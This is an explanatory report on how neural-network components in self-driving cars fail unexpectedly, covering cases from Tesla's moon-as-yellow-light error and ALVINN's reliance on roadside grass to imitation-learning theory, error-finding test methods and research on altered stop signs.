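# Unexpected failures of learned components in autonomous vehicles and road systems

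## What learned components do in a vehicle, and when a failure counts as unexpected

Many vehicles on public roads now depend on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. A part of a system that works this way is called a learned component. Learned components detect pedestrians and traffic lights in camera images, predict where other road users will go and, in some vehicles, choose the path. Some traffic cameras and signals also use them. Learned components handle scenes that nobody has managed to cover with written rules, but some of their failures have surprised the people who built them.

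One of the milder failures came to light in July 2021. As Tesla owner Jordan Nelson drove down a highway towards a low, unusually yellow moon, his car's touchscreen kept showing yellow traffic lights (Gulf Today, 2021). He posted a video on Twitter and complained that the car kept trying to slow down. When another user asked whether he could feel it, Nelson said there was no firm braking, only a slight hesitation when the light appeared on the screen, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*.

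A car using Tesla's Full Self-Driving mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and slowed down. The moon was a bright yellow disc a little above the road ahead, and slowing would have been the right response to a yellow light. A human driver would not make this mistake, because people know what the moon is and that it does not hang over the next junction. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) collected similar reports from owners, including cars that mistook the sun for a red light, a stop sign pictured on a billboard for a real one, and a Burger King sign that made a car begin to brake on a 40-mph road.

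### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain of stages into which engineers have traditionally divided driving. The first stage is sensing, which uses cameras, radar, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Localisation then locates the vehicle on a stored map. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and control converts that choice into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

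The camera records the moon correctly, but perception lists it as a yellow traffic light. The later stages then work as they should, with planning reducing the speed for the light and control carrying that out. The touchscreen displays what perception has found, and the false light appeared there, so the fault probably lay upstream of planning.

Molloy and McDermid (2022) write in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the decision-making stage has to treat perception's picture of the surroundings as true, because it has no other source to check the picture against. Even a faultless planner can therefore drive dangerously. Perception errors also affect prediction. If perception misclassifies an object, the forecast of where it will go next may be wrong too. Molloy and McDermid cite this as one factor identified by the official investigation of a fatal Uber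 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

Perception is the stage developers most often give to a network, because nobody knows how to write a rule that finds every pedestrian in an image. Prediction has also moved to networks. Planning relied largely on written rules for much longer, and control usually still uses conventional engineering formulas. In its release note for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which came out in 2024, Tesla said that a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. In Nelson's car, three years earlier, a network very likely produced the yellow-light detection and hand-written code responded to it.

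### One network in place of the chain

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out two drawbacks of dividing the system into stages: engineers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good driving, and a list of objects can leave out information the planner needs. An end-to-end model removes the hand-designed interfaces between stages. Engineers train one network as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi, besides Tesla, as developers taking this approach.

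The term is looser than it sounds. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system whose parts train together towards the final driving behaviour, even if the network keeps recognisable sections for objects or maps. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, also treats it as a way of training and not as a layout, in remarks that Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports. Waymo's own vehicles fit neither picture neatly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts:

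- an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions;
- a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for odd scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead;
- a decoder that forecasts other road users and generates the vehicle's path.

During training, error signals run back through all three. A separate layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer is also an AI-based system.

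Waymo justifies the extra layer by arguing that a pure end-to-end network is a black box whose decisions are hard to trace. As Axios noted, the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start. But Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at its rival Tesla, has also said that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug"; Tesla gave it up because human values were so hard to write as code. With separate stages, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the object list, which a single network may not produce.

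### Training, confidence and unfamiliar scenes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one to find traffic lights, engineers run it on images that people have labelled, compare each answer with the label, and compute an error. The training program then works backwards through the chain to find how the error depends on each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

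new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

No one writes a definition of a traffic light for the network. After many repetitions, it gives right answers on most of the training images and, if training goes well, on similar images it wasn't trained on.

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, networks that choose a path are commonly trained in two phases. In the first, imitation, the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded scenes. In the second, reinforcement learning, a program rewards the network for outcomes such as wide safety margins and smooth speed. This phase often takes place in simulation and concentrates on situations that the first phase handled badly. It is used because recordings of ordinary driving contain few or no rare events, and because people react to such events in different ways.

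Most perception networks also report a confidence score. A common method takes the raw score for each possible label, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power, and divides by the total for all labels. Raw scores of 4 for "yellow light", 1 for "red light" and 0 for "no light" give "yellow light" a confidence of about 94 per cent. This percentage only compares the listed labels with one another, and the network learned to assign the raw scores from whatever images the engineers had, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the label is right. Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training. The score also does not explain why the network chose a label, and MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* observed in 2016 that it may be hard to find out which feature of an image led to a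 mistake.

Engineers have to choose how confident the system must be before the vehicle acts. A lower threshold produces more false positives, where the system reports things that are not there, as it did with the moon, while a higher one produces more false negatives, where it misses things that are there. A missed obstacle is plainly the more frightening error, and Business Insider argued that it is better for a Tesla to detect too many lights and stop signs than too few. But false positives can also cause crashes. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a car that brakes hard for nothing and gets hit from behind.

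Many errors of both kinds stem from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the network is used. A change in the world can cause the shift, as when a fleet moves to a city with different signals. The network's own driving can also cause it, since a small steering error can bring the car into positions that human drivers seldom recorded, where further errors build up. Tesla has not published enough to show whether distribution shift explains the moon error. Any large collection of night driving will contain the moon, but a low yellow moon at the height of a traffic light may have been scarce in Tesla's data. Alternatively, the network may have relied on a shortcut, a cue such as a yellow glow above the road that gives right answers in training but is not what the task depends on.

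### Who is driving, and where

How much an error matters depends on whether a human is supposed to catch it. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. *Levels of Automation*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains the scale in plain language.

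| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives and watches |
| 1 | Helps with steering or with speed | Drives and watches |
| 2 | Helps with steering and speed together | Drives and watches |
| 3 | Drives, in some conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives, within a limited service area | Rides |
| 5 | Drives on all roads, in all conditions | Rides |

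Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, counts a prototype as an automated driving system even when a safety operator sits inside. Product names don't reliably indicate the level. Tesla called its feature Full Self-Driving, but it was Level 2, as Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* pointed out. Nelson was therefore legally the driver and responsible for correcting the slight hesitation.

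An automated driving system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, lists what manufacturers would have to describe, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Frank Schirrmeister of the chip-design company Arteris IP told Semiconductor Engineering that a car outside its domain, for instance when it meets an object it cannot classify, should pull over and stop safely.

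That advice is sound if the system can detect when it has left its domain. People describe the domain in human terms, such as "urban roads, clear weather, day or night", but a network's competence depends on its training data, so the two may not match. For example, a clear evening with a rising moon fits almost any such description, but the training data may not cover it.

### Three meanings of "unexpected"

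People call a failure unexpected for at least three reasons, and one failure may satisfy any of them without the others.

A failure is *unlisted* if it was not on any of the hazard lists that safety engineers draw up before a system goes into use. Molloy and McDermid describe the usual procedure, in which analysts start from the whole vehicle and consider what would happen if a function were missing (no brake on a slope), happened when it wasn't needed (emergency braking with a clear road), or was performed wrongly (too little steering for the bend). They then look for causes further down in the design. Molloy and McDermid call this a creative process, so the list depends on what the analysts can think of. Learned components make the work harder because analysts have no written specification of their behaviour to go through. Whether a failure counts as unlisted also depends on which entry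 one looks for. Any competent list would have included "brakes for no reason", but it may well have omitted the moon as a triggering condition, which is the circumstance on the road that turns a weakness into dangerous behaviour.

A failure is *non-human* if an attentive driver with the same view would not make it. The moon case clearly qualifies. Such failures matter most in driver assistance, where safety depends on a person stepping in at the right moment. Molloy and McDermid note that perception systems do better than people at some things and worse at others, so drivers cannot predict where errors will occur, and a software update can suddenly change the pattern.

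A failure is *late* if it appeared only after the system had passed its tests. Waymo, which has logged more than 200 million driverless miles, acknowledges that nobody can find every edge case beforehand. It reports that driving with no one at the wheel reveals situations that simulation and human supervision tend to hide. A safety driver who takes over early stops an error before its full consequences appear. In a test that replays recorded traffic, the other cars repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the tested vehicle does. Guan and colleagues add that scoring a planned path by its distance from the recorded one often fails to measure whether the system can recover from its own mistakes.

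A failure caused by glare can be unexpected in one sense but not in others. By 2016 Tesla was warning owners that Autopilot might work poorly in bright sunlight, so this kind of failure was listed, and glare also affects human drivers. But a particular glare failure could still be late if it turned up years after release. It is harder to say whether the failure with Nelson's moon was late. Owners had had the traffic-light feature for about fifteen months, since April 2020, but Tesla still called it a beta version and left it to them to switch on, so it may not have finished testing when it reached the public.

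### What a record can establish

A vehicle that brakes when nothing is in its way may have a faulty neural network, a dirty lens, an outdated map or a bug in ordinary code, and outsiders often cannot tell which. US law gives them limited help, because NHTSA's order lets a company request confidentiality for the three items in a crash report that outsiders would most want to read: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened.

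Every case needs one of three grades for whether a learned component caused the failure. The cause is *named* if the manufacturer, or an investigator with access to the vehicle's data, has stated that the component failed. It is *likely* if the visible evidence points to the component but no such source has confirmed it. It is *unassigned* if the record describes only what the whole vehicle did. Grades are easier to assign for end-to-end models but less informative, because a network that does all the driving is involved in nearly every driving error, and identifying it as the cause explains little about what went wrong inside it.

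By this rule, the moon case counts as likely. The false lights on the touchscreen point to perception, but SlashGear found no response from Tesla when it reported the video. In another case, a group of driverless cars lined up in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for several hours. That case was unassigned when Semiconductor Engineering described it, because no one had made the cause public. The same article includes a story from David Fritz, an executive at Siemens, about a car that mistook a multi-storey car park for a heap of crashed vehicles and drove around it. The article gives no maker, place or date, so there is no record to grade.

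## Networks trained to copy a human driver, 1989 to 2019

Training networks to copy human drivers is older than most of the other methods in use today. At the end of the 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. ALVINN was a small end-to-end model, and researchers were still working on some of its failures thirty years later.

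### ALVINN's design

The network had three layers, according to Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gave 960 input values. Each input was connected to all five units of a middle layer, and each of those was connected to all 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network therefore had 4,950 connections, very few by modern standards.

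Pomerleau did not train the network to switch on only the one correct output unit. He trained it to produce a hill of activity centred on the correct direction:

target for a unit = e^(−d²/10)

Here *e* is again 2.718, and d is the distance, counted in units, between that unit and the correct direction. If the correct direction falls halfway between two units, both have a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours 0.80 and the next pair 0.54. The program steered in the direction at the centre of the hill of output values. With these targets, slightly different views of a road require only slightly different outputs, which makes the task easier to learn. Pomerleau found in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), that networks trained to activate a single unit had 34 per cent more steering error.

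The first version of Pomerleau's network was trained on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. It drove the van at 3.5 mph along a 400-metre path through the campus woods, but it could not follow a sharp curve if the drawn roads were straighter than the real one. Pomerleau then trained the network on real driving. A person drove the van at about 4 mph for roughly five minutes, while the program paired camera images with the person's steering direction and adjusted the network's weights during the drive.

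### What a good driver's data leaves out

A careful driver stays near the middle of the road, so a recording of their driving contains almost no views from half a metre too far to the right, and no examples of steering back from there. When the network's small errors take the van there, its training does not determine how it will steer.

Pomerleau saw this problem and considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose, but decided against it. Someone would have had to switch the learning off during each swerve away from the centre, or the network would have learned to steer away from the centre as well as back to it. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances, which would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

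Instead he made the missing views in software. The program produced 14 more images from each camera image, showing how the road would look from seven positions to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres. It assumed flat ground and moved nearby pixels further than distant ones. A later version also rotated the images.

Each new image needed its own steering answer. The program assumed that the driver was heading for a point two or three seconds ahead, and worked out the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point:

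turning radius = (l² + d²) / 2d

Here l is the look-ahead distance, and d is how far to the side of the target the van would end up if it went straight. If the van is half a metre off centre on a straight road and the look-ahead distance is 20 metres, the turning radius is about 400 metres, which is a gentle correction.

Pomerleau tested the method on a narrow bicycle path with three networks, each trained on the same number of images. The training stretch ended in a long right-hand bend. The network trained only on the unaltered camera images, in order, soon ran off the right side of the path. The network trained with shifted images stayed on the path but drove on average 28.9 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. For the third network, Pomerleau also kept a store of 200 earlier images so that the final bend did not dominate the training. Its average offset was 2.7 cm,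 with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm.

Shifting a training image leaves an empty strip along one edge. The first version of the program filled this strip with the nearest available pixels, which smeared the painted road lines sideways. The length of the smear matched the size of the shift, and therefore the correct steering answer. The network learned to steer by the smear, which no real camera image contains, and drove poorly on its own. When Pomerleau had the program extend the lines along the direction of the road, steering error on 100 test images fell by 37 per cent.

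### The ditch, the grass and the bridge

ALVINN also learned shortcuts from real roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that Pomerleau trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on its right. The network drove well in that direction, but in the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the middle layer and found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had relied heavily on the ditch, which was on the left when the vehicle drove the other way.

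Popular accounts often tell the better-known case, which involves grass and a bridge, without a source, but Pomerleau described it first-hand in his thesis, dated February 1992. He had trained a network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway with grass along the entire left side. In the camera image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle was larger the further left the van was, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. The trained network had strong connections from the upper corners of the image and made little use of the middle and bottom, where the road was.

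The network drove the van for about four miles until it reached a bridge, where a concrete barrier stood in place of the grass. The van then swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over. The network's average steering error also more than doubled on the 32 recorded test images that showed a guardrail.

This report grades the cause of the failure as named, because the developer looked inside the network, found the cue it was using, and changed the training to remove it. Few later cases have such good evidence. The failure was also non-human, since a human driver does not lose track of the road when the verge changes.

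Pomerleau tried to fix the problem by adding random speckle to the training images, a standard way to stop a network from depending on accidental details, but this made the steering worse. The speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He argued that longer training drives would not have solved the problem either. Steering by the grass works on almost every stretch of highway, so a network trained to minimise its total error will still rely on the grass, even though this causes large errors on the few bridge images.

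Deliberately damaging the cue during training helped. In three out of four presentations of an image, the program added a false object or changed the brightness of an existing one, mostly near the upper corners. This made the grass unreliable as a cue, so the network came to depend on the line marking the left edge of the lane. Its best run covered 21.2 miles without intervention, including the same bridge, and ended when the width of the road changed. However, this method required Pomerleau to know roughly where the misleading features would appear.

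Later retellings differ in the details. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*, places the training on city streets in 1991 and describes Pomerleau grabbing the wheel. He may well have been the safety driver, but his thesis, written within about a year of the event, clearly describes a highway.

Time's *On the Road with ALVINN* describes another swerve, during a drive at 88 km/h. The vehicle lurched to the right across both lanes, then to the left onto the gravel shoulder, before the graduate student Todd Jochem took the wheel. By late 1994, according to The Robot Report, Pomerleau felt that limits on training speed and performance kept ALVINN from working well on all roads in all weather.

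### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzed mathematically the problem that Pomerleau had addressed with shifted images. Most machine learning theory assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training cases and do not depend on the network's answers. Driving breaks that assumption because each steering command changes the next camera image. Ross and Bagnell showed that errors can compound as a result.

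Suppose a network chooses a different action from the human in a fraction e of the situations that the *human* gets into, and that it then drives for T steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, says:

extra cost compared with the human ≤ e × T²

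The T² term is easiest to understand for a car that never returns to its course after an error. An error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Each error has a probability of about e, so the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about half of e × T².

A 100-second drive at ten decisions per second has 1,000 steps. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of extra faulty steps would be 0.1 if each error affected only the step on which it happened. For the car that never recovers, it is about 50, and the theorem's upper limit is 100. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure to 0.2 but raises the limit to 400.

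This limit describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues give examples in which the total penalty grows with the square of T, so no limit that grows more slowly can hold for all tasks, but a network that tends to drift back to the centre of its lane will do far better. The limit also becomes uninformative once e × T exceeds 1, because the total penalty over T steps cannot exceed T. The result explains why a network can score almost perfectly on recorded human driving and then drive badly, because the recording measures e only in situations the human driver encountered.

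### DAgger: asking the expert about the network's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that collects data where the network goes:

1. The expert drives, and the program trains a first network on the recorded situations and actions.
2. That network drives, and the program records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. The expert states, for each of these situations, what the right action would have been.
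4. The program adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new network on the whole collection.
5. The cycle repeats, and at the end the engineers keep the network that does best on validation data.

In the early rounds, the expert may take some of the decisions in step 2, because a poor first network would otherwise keep ending up in situations that a better one will never reach. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as ordinary imitation with an interactive loop for collecting data.

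The proof that this helps compares pairs of drives. In one, the network drives the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. The two drives differ in a single decision. The network gets that decision wrong with an average probability of e, now measured on the situations the *network* gets into, and a wrong decision costs at most some amount u before the expert has put things right. Going from a drive that is all expert to one that is all network takes T such changes, so:

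extra cost compared with the human ≤ u × e × T

If an expert can undo any single error in 5 steps, the limit for a 1,000-step drive with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is now 0.5 steps, compared with 100 for plain imitation.

The guarantee depends on several conditions, the most important being that errors are recoverable. A car can recover from steering slightly off centre, but perhaps not from pulling out in front of a lorry. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as T, and the bound on total error again grows with the square of T. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, error grows quadratically even for a learner that can query the expert at any time.

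A single network of the chosen type must also be able to match the expert across all the collected situations, or e stays high however long the loop runs. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u × T. The proof also assumes that the training method is "no-regret", so that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single network chosen with hindsight. If that average is low, at least one network in the series must have a low error on the situations its own driving produces. Ross and colleagues derive this guarantee for strongly convex error functions, which have a simple bowl shape. Deep networks generally do not have such error functions, so DAgger is still a sensible procedure for them but lacks the guarantee.

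Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where an early network's mistakes harm nobody. On a real road, a half-trained network's mistakes are dangerous, and people find it hard to say exactly how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. ALVINN's shifted images can be seen as an easier substitute, in which a formula supplies the correct steering instead of an expert. But they cover only errors of position and heading, and the formula doesn't account for other traffic.

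### Deep networks and far more data

Interest in copying drivers revived once larger networks became practical. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 adjustable weights on some 72 hours of driving. The network controlled only the steering. The training method was recognisably Pomerleau's. The recording cars carried three cameras side by side, and the left and right ones filmed off-centre views. Software generated the views in between and changed the steering value to one that would bring the car back to the centre in two seconds.

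NVIDIA reported that the car drove itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. The calculation counts each human intervention as six seconds of manual driving, so 98 per cent corresponds to one intervention every five minutes. This was impressive for a network that was never explicitly trained to detect lanes, but interventions were still far too frequent to remove the driver.

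In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo reported that plain imitation was not enough to train their driving network, even with 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. They had also made the task easier by using Waymo's perception system, so the network did not have to interpret camera images. It received a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles, and produced a path for a separate controller to follow.

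"ChauffeurNet" describes three changes to training by imitation. The first displaced the middle of recorded paths sideways and trained the network to return smoothly, which gave it the examples of recovery that the recordings lacked. The second added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so that the training error reflected more than distance from the human's path. The third switched off the imitation part of the error in some training examples, so that the network learned from the penalties instead.

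To find out what each change contributed, they ran an ablation, comparing versions of the network with and without particular parts. The tests used simulated situations such as a parked car blocking the way or a start from a displaced position on a bend. The versions trained with displaced paths got back on course, while the version trained without them had trouble doing so. Displaced paths alone did not teach the network to avoid hitting the parked car, but the penalties helped. Both results agree with Pomerleau's argument about the grass, that more of the same driving adds few examples of the situations a good driver avoids.

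### When extra information makes driving worse

*ChauffeurNet* also hid the car's own past movement from the network in half of the training examples. Knowing how the car has been moving surely helps a driver, but recent motion predicts the next motion so well that a network can score highly by continuing whatever the human was already doing.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a brake light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver is braking, so a network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on and give little weight to the pedestrian ahead. It predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly. When it drives alone, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the light can't tell it when to start. A network trained with the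 dashboard covered has to learn when to brake from the view of the road.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving comparison in which a network given past frames predicted the human's actions better than one given only the present frame, but drove only about half as far. They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. This could make the copied policy worse even when the expert's behaviour and the amount of training data stayed the same.

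More recordings of the same kind cannot show which cue is the cause, because the light and the braking always occur together. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network to work with many different subsets of the inputs. They then chose between the subsets either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, or by letting the policy act and measuring how well it did. Like DAgger, this method requires information from outside the recordings. The problem has persisted beyond the small networks of 2019. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still treats reliance on the car's own past speed and acceleration as a weakness of end-to-end models.

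In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on up to 100 hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks received a camera image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Some of the cars showed a form of causal confusion in which they stopped, for instance at a red light, and then did not start again.

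Codevilla and colleagues used the term "inertia problem" for a car's failure to move again after stopping. In the training data, a car waiting at a light spends many seconds at zero speed without accelerating and only a moment pulling away. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait produces about 300 frames that pair zero speed with no acceleration, and perhaps a handful that show the start. A network that learns to stay still whenever the speed is zero is therefore right for nearly every stationary frame, and its average error is tiny. On the road, that network keeps a stopped car from moving because the speed is still zero.

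More hours of driving data add both waiting and starts, so they don't correct the imbalance between the two. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image alone. This pushed it to detect signs in the scene that traffic is moving or the light has changed. The added task reduced the unwanted stops but did not eliminate them.

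## Laboratory searches for recognition errors since 2017

Average scores can hide the weaknesses of recognition networks, just as very low average errors on recorded driving hid the fault in the simulated cars that stayed stopped after the light changed. Developers commonly split a collection of images at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. A kind of scene that is rare in the training images is then just as rare in the test images, so a network can get it wrong every time with almost no effect on its score. From 2017, several research groups deliberately constructed such scenes.

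In these experiments, researchers test the network on its own, so they know which component failed, which is often unclear from crash records. They usually cannot tell whether the error would have changed how a real vehicle moved.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Programmers often judge how thorough a test is by counting the lines of code it runs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepXplore* that this count means little for a neural network, because every image passes through the same code. Testing three steering networks with ten random images ran every line of their code but strongly activated fewer than 4 per cent of the units in each. Pei and colleagues also describe a hypothetical network that tells faces from cars. If it mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, random tests will probably miss the error, because few photographs show such faces.

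Someone also has to supply the right answer for each new image, which is slow work. Pei and colleagues avoided it by giving the same image to three networks with the same task. Their program starts from an image on which the three agree and changes it step by step to raise a score:

score = other networks' confidence in the agreed answer − a × one network's confidence in it + b × output of an inactive unit

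The numbers a and b set the balance between the terms. Raising the score makes one network's output diverge from those of the other two and also activates units that earlier tests had left inactive. The arithmetic is much like that of training, except that the program adjusts the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. In the main driving tests, the program could only make the whole picture lighter or darker, which should not affect the steering.

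Pei and colleagues trained three variants of NVIDIA's 2016 steering network on recordings that the online school Udacity had published for a contest. All three scored above 99.9 per cent on the ordinary test images, measured by average squared error. From 2,000 starting images per network, the researchers' program produced 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that made the networks disagree. In one case, a network steered left for a road scene and right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong but does not show which one, and the method misses any error that all three share.

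Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, could test a single network. Their program added rain, fog or blur to an image, or changed its brightness or position slightly, and compared the network's answer with the human driver's steering for the original. It reported an error if:

(human's angle − network's angle for the altered image)² > λ × the network's usual average squared error

The number λ sets the tolerance. If λ is 5 and a network's usual squared error is 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, the network can be almost 14 degrees off before the program reports anything. Tian and colleagues tested the entries that finished second (Rambo), third (Chauffeur) and sixth (Epoch) in Udacity's contest.

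| Network | Usual squared error | Errors in rain | Errors in fog | Errors after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 27 | 4,112 | 715 |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 650 | 201 | 241 |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 64 | 135 | 194 |

The program reported 6,339 errors. The researchers looked at the images and judged 130 of the errors to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on the tolerance, λ. For simple changes such as blur and brightness, the program reported 23,391 errors with λ at 1, 330 at 5 and 3 at 10. The number of fog errors was less sensitive to the tolerance, and 2,801 remained even at the loosest setting.

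Retraining Epoch on images with artificial rain and fog cut its squared error on foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10. The test fog came from the same image-editing effect as the training fog, so this is weak evidence that retraining would help in real fog. Epoch and the other networks tested were contest entries that only steered, and no manufacturer had put them in a car for sale.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

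In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how an object's position and angle affect recognition. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights, against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, classified 83 per cent of them correctly in ordinary views. At random positions and angles, the median object was classified correctly in 3.09 per cent of images. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees from a correctly classified pose was typically enough to cause an error.

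The 3 per cent figure overstates the problem, because the random poses include buses hanging upside down in the air and objects so distant that they look tiny. Alcorn and colleagues call naming an object in every possible pose an ill-posed task. But some of these poses, such as that of an overturned lorry, do occur on roads, and a car badly needs to notice them. The network also failed on real photographs of vehicles in unusual positions.

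YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different image collection, also failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, so the errors were not specific to one network. Mislabelling an object is less serious than missing it, since a car can still brake for a bus that it has labelled as something else.

Later work compared networks with people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks pictures of objects and asked them to choose between two names for each, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9 per cent and the best pure vision network scored 70.1 per cent. Another network had already failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to the networks. On the rest, the best vision network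 still scored only 82 per cent.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both language and images, scored 97.7 per cent, so the weakness is not inherent to neural networks. However, a large model answering one question about one picture differs from a detector that must process many frames a second. People also did much worse on the rotated objects when the picture disappeared after 40 or 150 milliseconds.

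### Altered stop signs, and whether they matter to real cars

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network fail. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether such alterations work on real road signs. They trained two sign classifiers, which were 91 and 95.7 per cent accurate on ordinary test images. They photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away.

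With one set of stickers, the first classifier labelled the stop sign a 45-mph speed limit in all 15 photographs and in 84.8 per cent of the frames sampled from video taken from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The second classifier labelled its altered sign a speed limit of 80 in 12 of the 15 photographs and in 87.5 per cent of the video frames. A person would still have seen a stop sign, so the failure was non-human as defined here.

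Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that Eykholt and colleagues had made the attack too easy by cutting the sign out of each image by hand before giving it to the classifier. A detector in a car has to find the sign within the whole scene, and the sign's size, angle and position in the frame change as the car approaches. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the altered signs, using data that Eykholt and colleagues had shared, and both still recognised the signs.

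Eykholt and colleagues answered part of this. With less careful cropping, the classifiers gave the intended wrong answer in 70 and 60 per cent of cases, and a wrong answer of any kind in 90 and 100 per cent. The team also reported that an improved version of the method fooled a detector, but neither side had tested a production car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial sign recognition systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over well to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

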